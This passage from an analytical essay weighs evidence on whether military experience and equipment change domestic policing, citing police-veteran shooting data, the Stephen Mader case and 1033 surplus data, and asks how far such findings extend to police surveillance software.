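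The figure for veterans who were never deployed matters most for the boomerang thesis. They had no practice in controlling a foreign population, yet they were involved in more shootings than non-veterans. Training might explain this, or the kind of person who joins both the military and the police, or the assignments that supervisors give to veterans. Only the gap between deployed and never-deployed veterans could reflect experience abroad, and that gap is less certain than the figure for either group. A draft lottery would help separate these explanations, because chance would decide who served, but almost all veterans now in the police volunteered.

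Military experience can also make an officer more restrained. In 2016 Stephen Mader, a former Marine who had served in Afghanistan, was a police officer in Weirton, West Virginia. He held his fire when a distressed man with a gun asked to be shot, because he judged the man was not a threat. Another officer killed the man, whose gun turned out to be unloaded, and the city fired Mader.

### From rifles to software

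These findings don't apply well to surveillance software. A shooting produces a body, a report and usually an investigation, while a face search that leads officers to question the wrong person may produce no record that a researcher can get. Crime rates also don't measure many of the effects that matter, such as people staying away from protests. The finding that surplus equipment doesn't reduce crime is no reason to expect the same of surveillance. RAND's study of Baltimore's surveillance planes, for example, suggested that they did reduce crime.

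Results about veterans are even less transferable to surveillance. Whether an officer fires in a sudden confrontation is weak evidence of how an analyst at a desk would use Palantir.

The problems with the 1033 data are more relevant to surveillance. Counting software licences would be a worse measure than counting rifles, because a department can buy a face-matching system and never use it, or run thousands of searches on a neighbouring force's account. An update can also change what the software does without a new purchase.

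No published study appears to test directly whether surveillance software with a history in war or occupation changes policing more than similar software with a civilian history. Go's statistical work covers police departments of a century ago, and the export study by Beraja and colleagues doesn't single out products with a colonial history. A direct test could compare departments that bought link analysis software from a military supplier with similar departments that bought a civilian product, before and after each purchase. It would need both contracts and search logs, which police departments rarely publish.
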